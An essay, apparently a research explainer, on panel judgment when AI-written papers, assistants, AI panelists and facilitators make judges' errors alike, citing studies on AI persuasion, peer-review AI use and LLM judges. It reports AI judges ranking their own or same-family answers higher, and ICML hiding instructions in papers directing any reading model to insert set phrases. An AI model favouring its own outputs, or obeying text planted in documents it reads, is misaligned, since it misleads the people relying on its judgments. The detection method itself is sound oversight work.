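Suppose six of the twelve judges make errors with variance 1, the other six make errors with variance 2, and all the errors are uncorrelated. With equal weights, the variance of the panel's average is 0.125. The best possible weights give the better six twice the weight of the others and reduce the variance by 11%, to 0.111. If the editor mistakenly gives the worse six twice the weight instead, the variance is 0.167, 33% higher than with equal weights.

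The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the editor in this example should use unequal weights only if at least 75% sure that they favour the right people. Nothing above justifies that much confidence on the question of whether copied minds count once or twice.

Performance weighting might be possible for narrower questions, such as whether a paper's conclusion follows from its premises. The seeds could be old arguments with known flaws, rewritten so that panelists don't recognise them. The editor would need many seeds. If one philosopher finds 80% of such flaws and another finds 60%, the weaker one has about a 22% chance of doing at least as well on a ten-question test. With forty questions, the chance falls to about 3%. The editor should also check that weights based on some of the seeds beat equal weights on the rest, and should use the weights only for the question that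 the seeds resemble.

For everything else, the editor should register equal weights in advance. The forecasts are still worth collecting because they can show which answers to examine. When a minority answer is surprisingly popular, as the "succeeds" verdict from five philosophers was, the editor should read the minority's reasons and ask what they read before voting. If all five name the same article, the editor should check it before counting their votes as five separate judgments.

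## How AI-written arguments and AI assistants make human judges' errors alike

Five philosophers had read the same mistaken reply, so their five votes shared a source. All twelve votes share a source when the panel judges a paper written by an AI system, or when every panelist asks the same AI assistant for an opinion. Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model control what panelists learn from each other, but nobody designed them to handle an influence that reaches each panelist separately.

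### A shared part and an individual part

Take a panel that scores many papers from 0 to 100, and suppose that each paper has a correct score. Each judge's error then has two parts:

**judge's error = shared part + individual part**

The shared part is the same for everyone on the panel. It might come from the paper's wording or from an assistant they all used. The individual part comes from a judge's own misreadings and background. Suppose that the shared part has a spread (standard deviation) of 10 points from paper to paper, that the individual part has a spread of 20, and that all these parts are unrelated. Averaging n judges shrinks only the individual part:

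**spread of the average's error = √(10² + 20²/n)**

For twelve judges this is √(100 + 33.3), or about 11.5 points. For a hundred it is 10.2, and it never falls below 10, however large the panel. Without the shared error, it would be 5.8 for twelve judges. This calculation is equivalent to the effective-number formula with an error correlation of 0.2.

The scores alone don't show how large the judges' shared error is, because twelve scores for one paper scatter around their average by about 20 points whether that error is 0 or 50 points.

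Dividing the panel among sources helps. If three groups of four judges each rely on a different source, and the sources' errors are unrelated, the spread falls to √(33.3 + 33.3), or 8.2, which is lower than any number of judges could reach with a single source.

### Twelve readers of one persuasive text

The largest relevant experiments come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), first released in June. In three of the four studies, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Participants talked with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, or with a chatbot discussing something neutral.

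The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also almost unable to tell who was misleading them. Their sense that a partner had made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's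 claims that were false.

It is unclear how much of this applies to philosophers reading a journal article. The participants were online survey takers who had 15 minutes and no reason to look for a missing premise. AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, falling from 7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge to 5.4 at the 75th. The difference is small, and both groups were laypeople, so any estimate for specialists would be a guess.

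Unlike a chatbot, an article also can't answer a reader's doubts as they come up. A human with six months to write a paper can include as many claims as they like, so if speed and volume explain the AI's lead, a human author should be able to match it in an article.

The editor would have this problem even if AI were no more persuasive than people, since a brilliant human stylist also moves twelve readers in the same direction. The difference with AI is that a few models can write a great many papers, so one model's slant will turn up in many of them.

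Not all of the movement is an error. If the argument about copied minds justifies raising a reader's score by 5 points and the paper raises it by 13, only the other 8 points are a shared error. The experiments measured the total movement, and on policy questions nobody could say how much of it was justified.

The shift in opinion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. A panel that seals its answers on the day of reading therefore does so when the influence is near its strongest. The editor could ask for another rating a few months later, though readers forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

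Editors of philosophy journals say they have not yet seen an AI-written paper good enough to worry about. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote that he had suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, and he noticed another only after the referees had reported. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as an editor and referee, said they tend to go on for pages while saying very little. This is only mildly reassuring, because editors suspect papers that read badly and would not suspect a well-made AI paper.

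### Twelve judges and a few assistants

Panelists may also ask an AI system about the paper before they seal their answers. The best evidence on how common this is comes from machine learning conferences, which have begun to study their own reviewers.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions. Some reviewers were forbidden to use language models. Others could use them to understand a paper or polish their prose, but not to judge the work. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the first group admitted using a language model anyway, and 36.5% of the second admitted at least one forbidden use. Some reviewers said their workload overwhelmed them. One said that they might have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

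The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written. It labelled 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% of the other reviews. Pangram makes mistakes, but even allowing generously for them, many reviewers broke the ban.

Papers' average scores were almost the same under both policies, at 3.31 out of 6 for papers the organisers had randomly moved to the ban and 3.32 for those that stayed under the permissive rule. Reviewers' errors can become more alike without changing the average, but more shared error would tend to push papers' mean scores further apart. The spread of those scores was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the permissive rule, which is modest evidence against a large effect on scores. The evidence is only modest because so many reviewers broke the ban that the two groups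 differed less than the rules suggest.

The evidence from philosophy is only anecdotal. According to Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, a doctoral student realised months after a rejection that the friendlier of two referee reports looked AI-written. Two detection programs also flagged it, though the student knew that such programs are not very reliable. The site's editor, Justin Weinberg, could not recall receiving such a complaint before, and he took that as a sign that it was not the first case. Among publishers, Elsevier bars referees from using AI to assess a paper or even to polish the report, while Taylor & Francis allows AI help with language.

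Whether reviewers find different problems is a better measure of their independence than their scores, and here the evidence is more worrying. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured the overlap between reviews for ICLR, another large machine learning conference, by counting the problems that two reviews of the same paper shared and dividing by the number in the shorter list. This overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. The average review listed about as many problems as before, but a third reviewer added only 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12.

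Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than unflagged pairs on the same paper, by 4.5 points in the last two years. Gusev tested whether similar wording merely made the critiques easier to match by having an AI model reword human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping their content. The rewording raised overlap by less than one point.

This doesn't prove that AI assistants caused the change. Unflagged pairs also became more alike, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which may reflect AI use that leaves no trace in the text or something unrelated. An AI model also extracted and matched the criticisms. Other models largely agreed with its matching, but they could share its mistakes. Still, the figures are consistent with a direct comparison of AI and human reviews. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists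 rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Reviews by different companies' AI models overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for reviews by different people.

The same scientists thought well of the AI reviews. The best model scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, and no human had mentioned about a quarter of the problems that the AI systems raised. An assistant might well point out to all twelve philosophers that "exactly alike" does not imply "only one", and they would then share an insight. But if the assistant misses the gap, none of the philosophers who ask it will be warned. In the comments on Weinberg's post about referees, one philosopher described giving a rough draft to Claude Opus 4.6, which called the paper publishable with minor revisions. It overlooked an inference that needed a further assumption, which a colleague later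 caught.

Having judges use assistants from different companies helps only a little. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. If three groups of four judges each rely on a different assistant, and the assistants' errors are that closely related, the spread of the panel's average falls only from 11.5 to 10.9. With unrelated sources, it would be 8.2.

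The 0.77 figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the distance between a forecast and what happened, so an event that surprised everyone counts as a shared error even if the forecasters reasoned perfectly. The models are also old now. He looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, and found none beyond what the truth would explain, though the test was too small to detect a slight effect.

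### Better judges, worse panels

Panelists will want to use an assistant because, in experiments, assistants have made individuals' forecasts more accurate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions, and those with a frontier assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker one. Even an assistant designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates improved accuracy.

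An assistant can still make a panel's average less accurate while making each judge more accurate. Suppose that twelve judges working alone have only individual errors, with a spread of 20 points. An assistant reduces that spread to 12 points but adds an error that all the judges share, with a spread of 10 points.

| | Spread of one judge's error | Spread of the average of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 20 | 5.8 |
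| With the assistant | 15.6 | 10.6 |

Each judge has a good reason to consult the assistant because it improves their own answer, but the editor has a good reason to prefer that they don't, because it makes their errors alike. The numbers are invented, and if the judges already shared a large error from their training, an accurate assistant could improve the panel's answer too.

AI assistants can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants without access to AI suspended judgment at a rate of 0.36. Merely being able to ask an AI tool almost eliminated suspended judgment, and access to AI advice nearly doubled reported confidence. On the editor's form, a philosopher who would have written "I can't tell whether premise 2 is true" may write 0.7 after asking an assistant. The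 editor would then see what looks like another vote instead of learning that the philosopher couldn't tell.

Whether AI help makes people's own ideas more alike seems to depend on the kind of help. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas from people with ideas GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote on their own, and the AI ideas were less varied in all five datasets. In an experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people revised an idea with an AI system. The revised ideas were more varied than the first ones when the AI asked questions, and less varied when it made suggestions or led the work. The researchers call that analysis exploratory.

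When AI agents make decisions for people, the variety of those decisions also depends on what the agents know about the people. In *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), generic agents made far less varied choices than people did, while most agents with personal information made choices at least as varied as people's. These studies concern products and preferences. None of them involved looking for flaws in an argument, which is where a panel needs variety.

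### Is human authorship evidence?

Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the framing experiments with Cushman, claims that an expert's authorship is evidence in a view's favour. In a July 2026 post that Daily Nous quotes at length, he used this claim to argue that journals should reject AI-written submissions. Readers can't check every detail outside their own specialty, so they rely on signs of quality such as publication in a leading journal. Expert authorship is another such sign, because an expert's choice of words reflects distinctions the expert may not consciously notice.

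In his view, an expert who merely approves an AI's draft does not supply the same evidence as one who writes their own, because a reader can accept an approximate word while a writer has to search for the right one.

Schwitzgebel, one of the judges, also asks how far he should let an author's presuppositions "slip gently into my brain, silently strengthening my own associations and predilections". This influence is the part of the error that judges share. If he is right to worry, a panelist may check every step of the paper on copied minds and still absorb its way of describing the problem. For example, the paper might refer throughout to "the experience" that two computers "share", which assumes the conclusion before the argument begins.

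Of the several philosophers who replied, Eli Alshanetsky raised the most practical objection. He agrees that an expert's words carry information but points out that journals have no public way to verify who wrote a text. A ban would depend on authors' promises and editors' hunches about style, which would favour people the editor already trusts and undermine anonymous review. Matthew Braham linked to a test in which readers try to tell human hotel reviews from AI ones, and reported that his colleagues got between 53% and 66% right. Another reader objected that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, which makes AI-written ones hard to detect.

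Dale Miller argued that once *Ethics* has published a paper, it hardly matters that a human wrote it, because the journal's selection is much stronger evidence of quality. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that even the best journals publish papers of very uneven quality, and that authors have usually thought about their topic far more than the referees have. Miller conceded the point for authors whose work he knows, but not for strangers.

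Miller's reply is convincing for readers, but it is no use to the editor, who has to make the selection that readers later rely on. A panelist who knows that an AI wrote the paper has reason to slow down at a smooth passage, as one commenter had learned to do. The commenter used to assume that any difficult passage by a human author would make sense with enough effort, but no longer assumes this about Claude's writing.

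The editor already planned to hide the author's identity until the panel had judged the argument. If the panel judged it again after learning who the author was, the editor could see how much their judgments changed.

### Asking first, and assigning the reading at random

The quickest remedy is already on the editor's form, which asks for each philosopher's probability before they open the file. This takes a few minutes and gives the only answers that the text cannot have influenced. The editor has to word the question without using the paper's vocabulary, since "Can two computers share one experience?" already favors the paper's answer.

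A prior judgment can reveal that, say, eleven of the twelve moved towards the conclusion, but it cannot explain why. They might have moved because the argument is good. To separate the argument's contribution from the writing's, the editor can assign the reading at random:

| Group | What it reads | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI-written paper | How far the paper moves its readers |
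| 2 | A human philosopher's case for the same conclusion | Against group 1: whether the AI's version moves people further |
| 3 | The AI-written paper, then a rebuttal | Against group 1: how much of the movement survives an objection |

If the human case uses a different argument, the first comparison can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the prose. The editor would do better to have a philosopher restate the AI's argument from a bare list of its premises, ideally for several papers, since any two texts differ in many ways besides who wrote them.

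The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. If the shifts in philosophers' views have a standard deviation of 12 points, each group needs about 14 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, which is roughly the difference between the AI conversations and a neutral chat. Detecting a 5-point difference, close to the gap between the AI and the debaters, takes about 91 people per group. An editor with twelve philosophers cannot run this test on one paper. A journal could test every AI-written submission and pool the results over a few years, and so could the AI Philosophy Competition, which will have many essays to choose from.

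Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that randomly assigning participants and collecting ratings before and after works with thousands of laypeople in conversation, but nobody seems to have tried it with experts judging papers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some support for the third group. Its main result, stated in the title, comes from experiments in which participants reported their beliefs and confidence again after a debate.

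But a rebuttal is also a persuasive text, so a fluent attack on a sound paper can lead the whole panel to judge it too harshly. If the same model wrote both documents, the rebuttal may also omit a flaw hidden in the paper it criticizes. A human critic who has not seen the panel's answers is a safer author, but will need a week or two and probably a fee.

### Rival schools

An editor can also choose panelists whose training gives them different blind spots. For the paper on copied minds, one group of four might think that a mind is a pattern, and that two runs of the same pattern are therefore one mind. Another might think that every physical process has its own experiences, and a third might reject both views. Each group discusses the paper separately and reports its own result.

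Drawing judges from three schools reduces the shared errors that come from training, but not those that come from the text, since all three groups read the same one. Suppose each source accounts for half of the shared variance in the model. If the errors from training are unrelated across schools, the spread of the panel's average falls from 11.5 to √(50 + 50/3 + 33.3), or 10.0, which is a small improvement for the effort.

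One difficulty with this remedy is deciding what counts as a school. This choice affects the result, because giving three schools equal weight can give a view held by 5% of philosophers a third of the vote. Panelists may also be so committed to their schools that reading the paper changes nobody's mind, in which case the result only reflects what they already believed. I have found no test of this remedy on philosophical questions, and the case for it rests on the arithmetic.

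The reports are probably more useful kept separate than averaged. If the group most sympathetic to the conclusion names the missing premise as the main weakness, the editor learns something that an average of 0.57 would not show.

### Closed rooms and declared use

A supervised session without AI prevents panelists from using assistants while they judge the paper. The twelve philosophers read it in a room, or on camera, and seal their answers before leaving. The drawbacks are considerable. The philosophers give up a day and go without their libraries and their colleagues' articles, and those working in a second language lose help that they may reasonably want. Some good objections also take a week to think of. And the session can't remove what a panelist learned from an assistant the month before, or the influence of the paper itself.

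Instructing judges without supervising them takes much less effort but only partly works. At ICML the ban changed behaviour, since more reviews looked human-written under it, but more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban ignored it. The organisers also hid instructions in each file telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in its output. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that this caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban and led the conference to reject 497 submissions by offending reviewers. The method was meant to catch only the crudest violations, and several survey respondents thought it was already obsolete.

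Panelists can seal a first answer in a closed room without AI, then take the paper home, consult whatever they like, including an AI assistant, and seal a second answer. This follows IDEA's structure, with the assistant replacing the discussion. The closed session can be short, because the editor needs only each panelist's first verdict and strongest objection from it.

Asking panelists to declare their use of AI assistants takes little extra effort, since the question about prior exposure already covers AI systems. Panelists would add which assistant they used, whether they asked it before or after forming a view, and what it told them that they had not thought of. The editor can then treat people who relied on the same assistant as a cluster, as with the five who had read the same article.

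The weakness of asking judges to declare AI use is that people often don't. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cites a study of 75,000 papers published after the major publishers announced their AI policies, of which only 76 disclosed any AI help. The ICML survey was anonymous, and people would presumably admit AI use less often on a signed form. An editor can't check the forms with a detector either. The one Gusev used flagged 39.5% of human reviews from before ChatGPT after an AI had only polished their language, so it would flag many people who used AI just to tidy their grammar. Judges are more likely to answer honestly if the editor promises in advance that no answer will disqualify anyone, and uses the answers only to group the judgments.

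Some of the ICML respondents went further and suggested that the conference supply a vetted assistant that logs every exchange. An editor who did this for a panel would know exactly what each philosopher had asked and been told. The editor could also set the assistant to ask questions and never give a verdict, the kind of help that widened people's ideas in the experiment on revising them. The assistant might ask a panelist, "What supports the step from premise 1 to the conclusion?", and the panelist would have to find the answer alone. The drawback is that all twelve panelists would use the same assistant, and its questions would determine which parts of the paper they examined most closely.

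## AI systems as panelists and facilitators

A language model can also serve as a panelist or facilitator. Either role would make elicitation much faster. A three-round Delphi with human experts typically takes three to four months, while a panel of language models can finish in minutes.

### A Delphi panel without people

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models in every role. They gave a single model five personas, which are written descriptions of experts for it to imitate. For questions about cybercrime, the personas were a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas went through the usual Delphi rounds, and a language model acted as mediator and wrote the summaries. Repeating one human study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

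The researchers first tested the panelists on questions with known answers. They took three published benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

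That is a good result for the panelists but weak evidence about Delphi, because the panel answered only once and saw no summary. The panelists also depended on knowing which AI systems they were rating. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.30 on one benchmark and negative on the other two.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In one, SaferAI's study of five hacking puzzles, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one panel and Opus 4.1 within 12.8. Matching one panel is a weak test when the human panels disagree this much.

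The models diverged more on quantities with no upper limit. One question took a baseline of 10 criminal groups without AI and asked how many there would be if AI could solve the hardest puzzles. The median answer was 30 for the human experts, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1.

### Five personas on one model

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the panelists' estimates differed, on average, in one of the cybercrime studies:

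| What differs between the two panelists | Before the mediator's summary | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The persona (same model) | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| The model (same persona) | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona. The summary removed most of the difference between personas but hardly any between models.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many independent judges five personas on the same model are equivalent to. The estimate assumes that each panelist's error has one part from the model and one from the persona, with sizes proportional to the differences in the table. Before the summary, the model's share of the variance is 4.8² / (4.8² + 2.4²), or 0.8, so the errors of two personas on the same model correlate at 0.8. Five personas are therefore equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent judges.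 After the summary, the correlation is 0.99 and five personas are equivalent to 1.01 judges. Two models are too few to measure the model's part well, and the estimate ignores mistakes that both models make. Including those mistakes would bring the 1.2 even closer to one.

Agreement to within half a point among twelve AI experts may therefore be one opinion repeated twelve times. In another test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the panel's estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

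The mediator's summary made the panel worse on one question. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted the amount that paying victims hand over, and the median of the human experts' first estimates was $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000.

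The network defender was the exception on both models. On Opus 4.1, this persona first answered $575,000. The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert was notably higher. The network defender then lowered its estimate to $275,000. On GPT-5.1, the same persona kept its estimate and wrote that the others might be mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

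The mediator's summary on Opus 4.1 was accurate, but the four mistaken personas had not mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons. It appeared only in the model's intermediate working, so the mediator could not pass on the information that would have exposed the mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist's starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

The same case also gives a reason to use personas, since they can reveal that a question is ambiguous. An organiser who had asked each model once would probably have received the wrong reading, with no sign that another existed. Agreement among personas still adds almost no evidence for an answer.

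### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies are better candidates for separate judges, but their errors are far from independent. Spiro found that the forecasting errors of three models correlated at 0.77, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, five models are equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, while five people whose errors correlate at 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8. The two correlations come from different sets of questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

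Choosing the best model from each company may not make the panel's errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

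Strong models may make the same errors partly because the questions they still miss are flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists this as a possible explanation for a similar pattern, along with shared training data and misconceptions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. The sample was too small to show that the models chose the same wrong answers more often than by chance.

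The evidence most relevant to the editor comes from tasks that require judgment. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) gave twelve open-weight models pairs of replies to the same hateful post and asked which reply was better, allowing ties. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. One model that matched the experts relatively well had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other eleven models and 0.11 with the human experts.

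The gap was widest on whether a reply could be posted without editing. On that question the model's kappa with the experts was at most 0.04, but its kappa with one other model reached 0.75, so someone who saw only the models' verdicts would have thought them reliable.

The expert preferences in this comparison are also imperfect. The experts scored each reply separately on a short scale, and the researchers derived preferences from those scores, which left about half of the pairs tied. The models tested are well behind the current best. Still, they agreed with each other about something that the experts' scores did not capture, and the models' answers alone would not have revealed this.

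The editor could include AI models on the panel judging the paper about copied minds, sealing their answers, reporting them separately from the philosophers' answers, and counting all models from one company as at most one judge. The models' objections don't need to be discounted this way, because any philosopher can check them.

### People on the panel, with AI support

*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) keeps human experts on the panel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises published evidence from sources a human facilitator chose, and the facilitator checks its work before any panelist sees it. Gemini also answers the questionnaire so the organisers can compare its answers with people's.

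Gemini matched 95% of the conclusions in six published expert consensus documents, on subjects such as insomnia and concussion, using only evidence from before each document appeared. It also agreed in direction with six clinicians on 95% of a set of insomnia questions. Two panels of six coaches and academics then reached consensus on over 90% of questions about endurance and strength training.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Gemini could consult only certain documents, but it may have learned the published conclusions in training. The two training panels answered only once, so the study did not test AI-written feedback between rounds. The facilitator also prompted the AI, classified the panelists' reasons and decided which conflicting answers were compatible, so one person's judgment affected every result.

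An AI's summary of the evidence could also anchor the whole panel, so the organiser should hold it back until the panelists have given their first estimates, as the IDEA guide advises for background data.

### Who writes the feedback

Suppose the editor asks a language model to summarize the twelve sealed forms. The model might write, "Most panelists found the argument persuasive, though some wanted the second step clarified." Or it might write, "Four panelists object that two experiences can be exactly alike and still be two, and no one else answers this." Both sentences are accurate, but the first would put pressure on the four sceptics to give way, while the second would give the other eight an objection to check. All twelve read the same summary before answering again, so they would share any error its slant caused.

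A human facilitator has this power too. Speed and Metwally note that facilitators' framing affects how the panel's views are reported back to it. Many of Dalkey's students moved straight to a figure printed on their feedback. A human facilitator can also have a stake in the result, or get tired halfway through twelve long forms.

However, a good human facilitator may notice that two answers seem to address different questions and phone the panelists to find out why. The mediator in the ransom case only summarised what it received. Human facilitators also vary in their habits, whereas if many journals used the same model, its tendencies would affect all of their panels. But an editor can publish an AI facilitator's exact instructions and run it again on the same forms, which nobody can do with a person.

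The editor can check a summary before the panel reads it. The most useful check is to compare two summaries from different sources, such as a language model and a philosopher who isn't on the panel. If only one includes the missing premise, the editor knows the other is incomplete. Comparing summaries from two models is a weaker check, because both may leave out the same objection.

The editor could also send one summary to six philosophers and the other to the remaining six, and compare how much each group's judgments change. With groups this small, only a large difference would be noticeable.

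The editor can also show each panelist the sentence that describes their objection and ask whether it is fair. To test the AI facilitator itself, the editor can add a thirteenth form containing a serious invented objection, check whether it appears in a draft, and then discard that draft. SaferAI's researchers similarly planted false probabilities to test a reviewer. The final summary should include the panelists' reasons in their own words. It should not label any answer as unusually high or low, because that label may have helped to change the answer of the one persona that had read the ransom question correctly.

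### When the judge is related to the author

An AI panelist or facilitator may be the same model that wrote the paper under review, or another model from the same company. Researchers have tested whether models favour text like their own. Counting how often a model picks its own answer is a misleading measure of this bias, because that answer may be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. The eight judges together ranked Claude Opus 5's answers first by a wide margin, so the fact that it ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers does not by itself show extreme favouritism.

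Each of the eight models ranked its own answer higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Alibaba's smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a journal used a single model to rank eight papers, a shift of that size could decide which came first.

Hiding the authors' names gives little protection against the effect, which appeared while the names were hidden. The effect fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when the researchers revealed them. The study does not yet establish which judges were right, because the doctors have not finished reviewing the answers.

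AI judges also favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models on pairs of answers and never let a model judge its own. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges.

Familiarity may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each word it reads, and judges found text by models in their own family much easier to predict. Controlling for predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect.

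Other results are less consistent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares model judges with human labels and reports that, in most pairings of a judge with a related author model, the judge favours the author's work more than the human labels do. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes similar adjustments and reports no detectable preference for the judge's own model family in any of three models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other AI judges had scored as equally good. Eight of the models favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

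How a model rates its own text therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the rating is measured. None of these studies tested philosophical arguments, so the editor cannot predict how a particular judge would rate the paper on copied minds. The safe course is to use no model from the author's family as a panelist or facilitator.

That rule does not remove a preference for model-written text that models from different companies share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text, though the study could have missed an effect of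 about three percentage points or less. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

If unrelated judges also like AI prose, the editor can try rewriting the answers in one style. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which doing this to both answers cut self-preference by a third to a half. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. But Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias with and without a list of criteria, perhaps because their judges still finished with an overall ranking.

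For the paper on copied minds, the editor could give the AI judges only a numbered list of the premises and the conclusion, and ask about each step separately. A philosopher should write the list, because a language model might add the missing premise without mentioning that the paper lacks it. The AI judges would then assess a better argument than the one in the paper.
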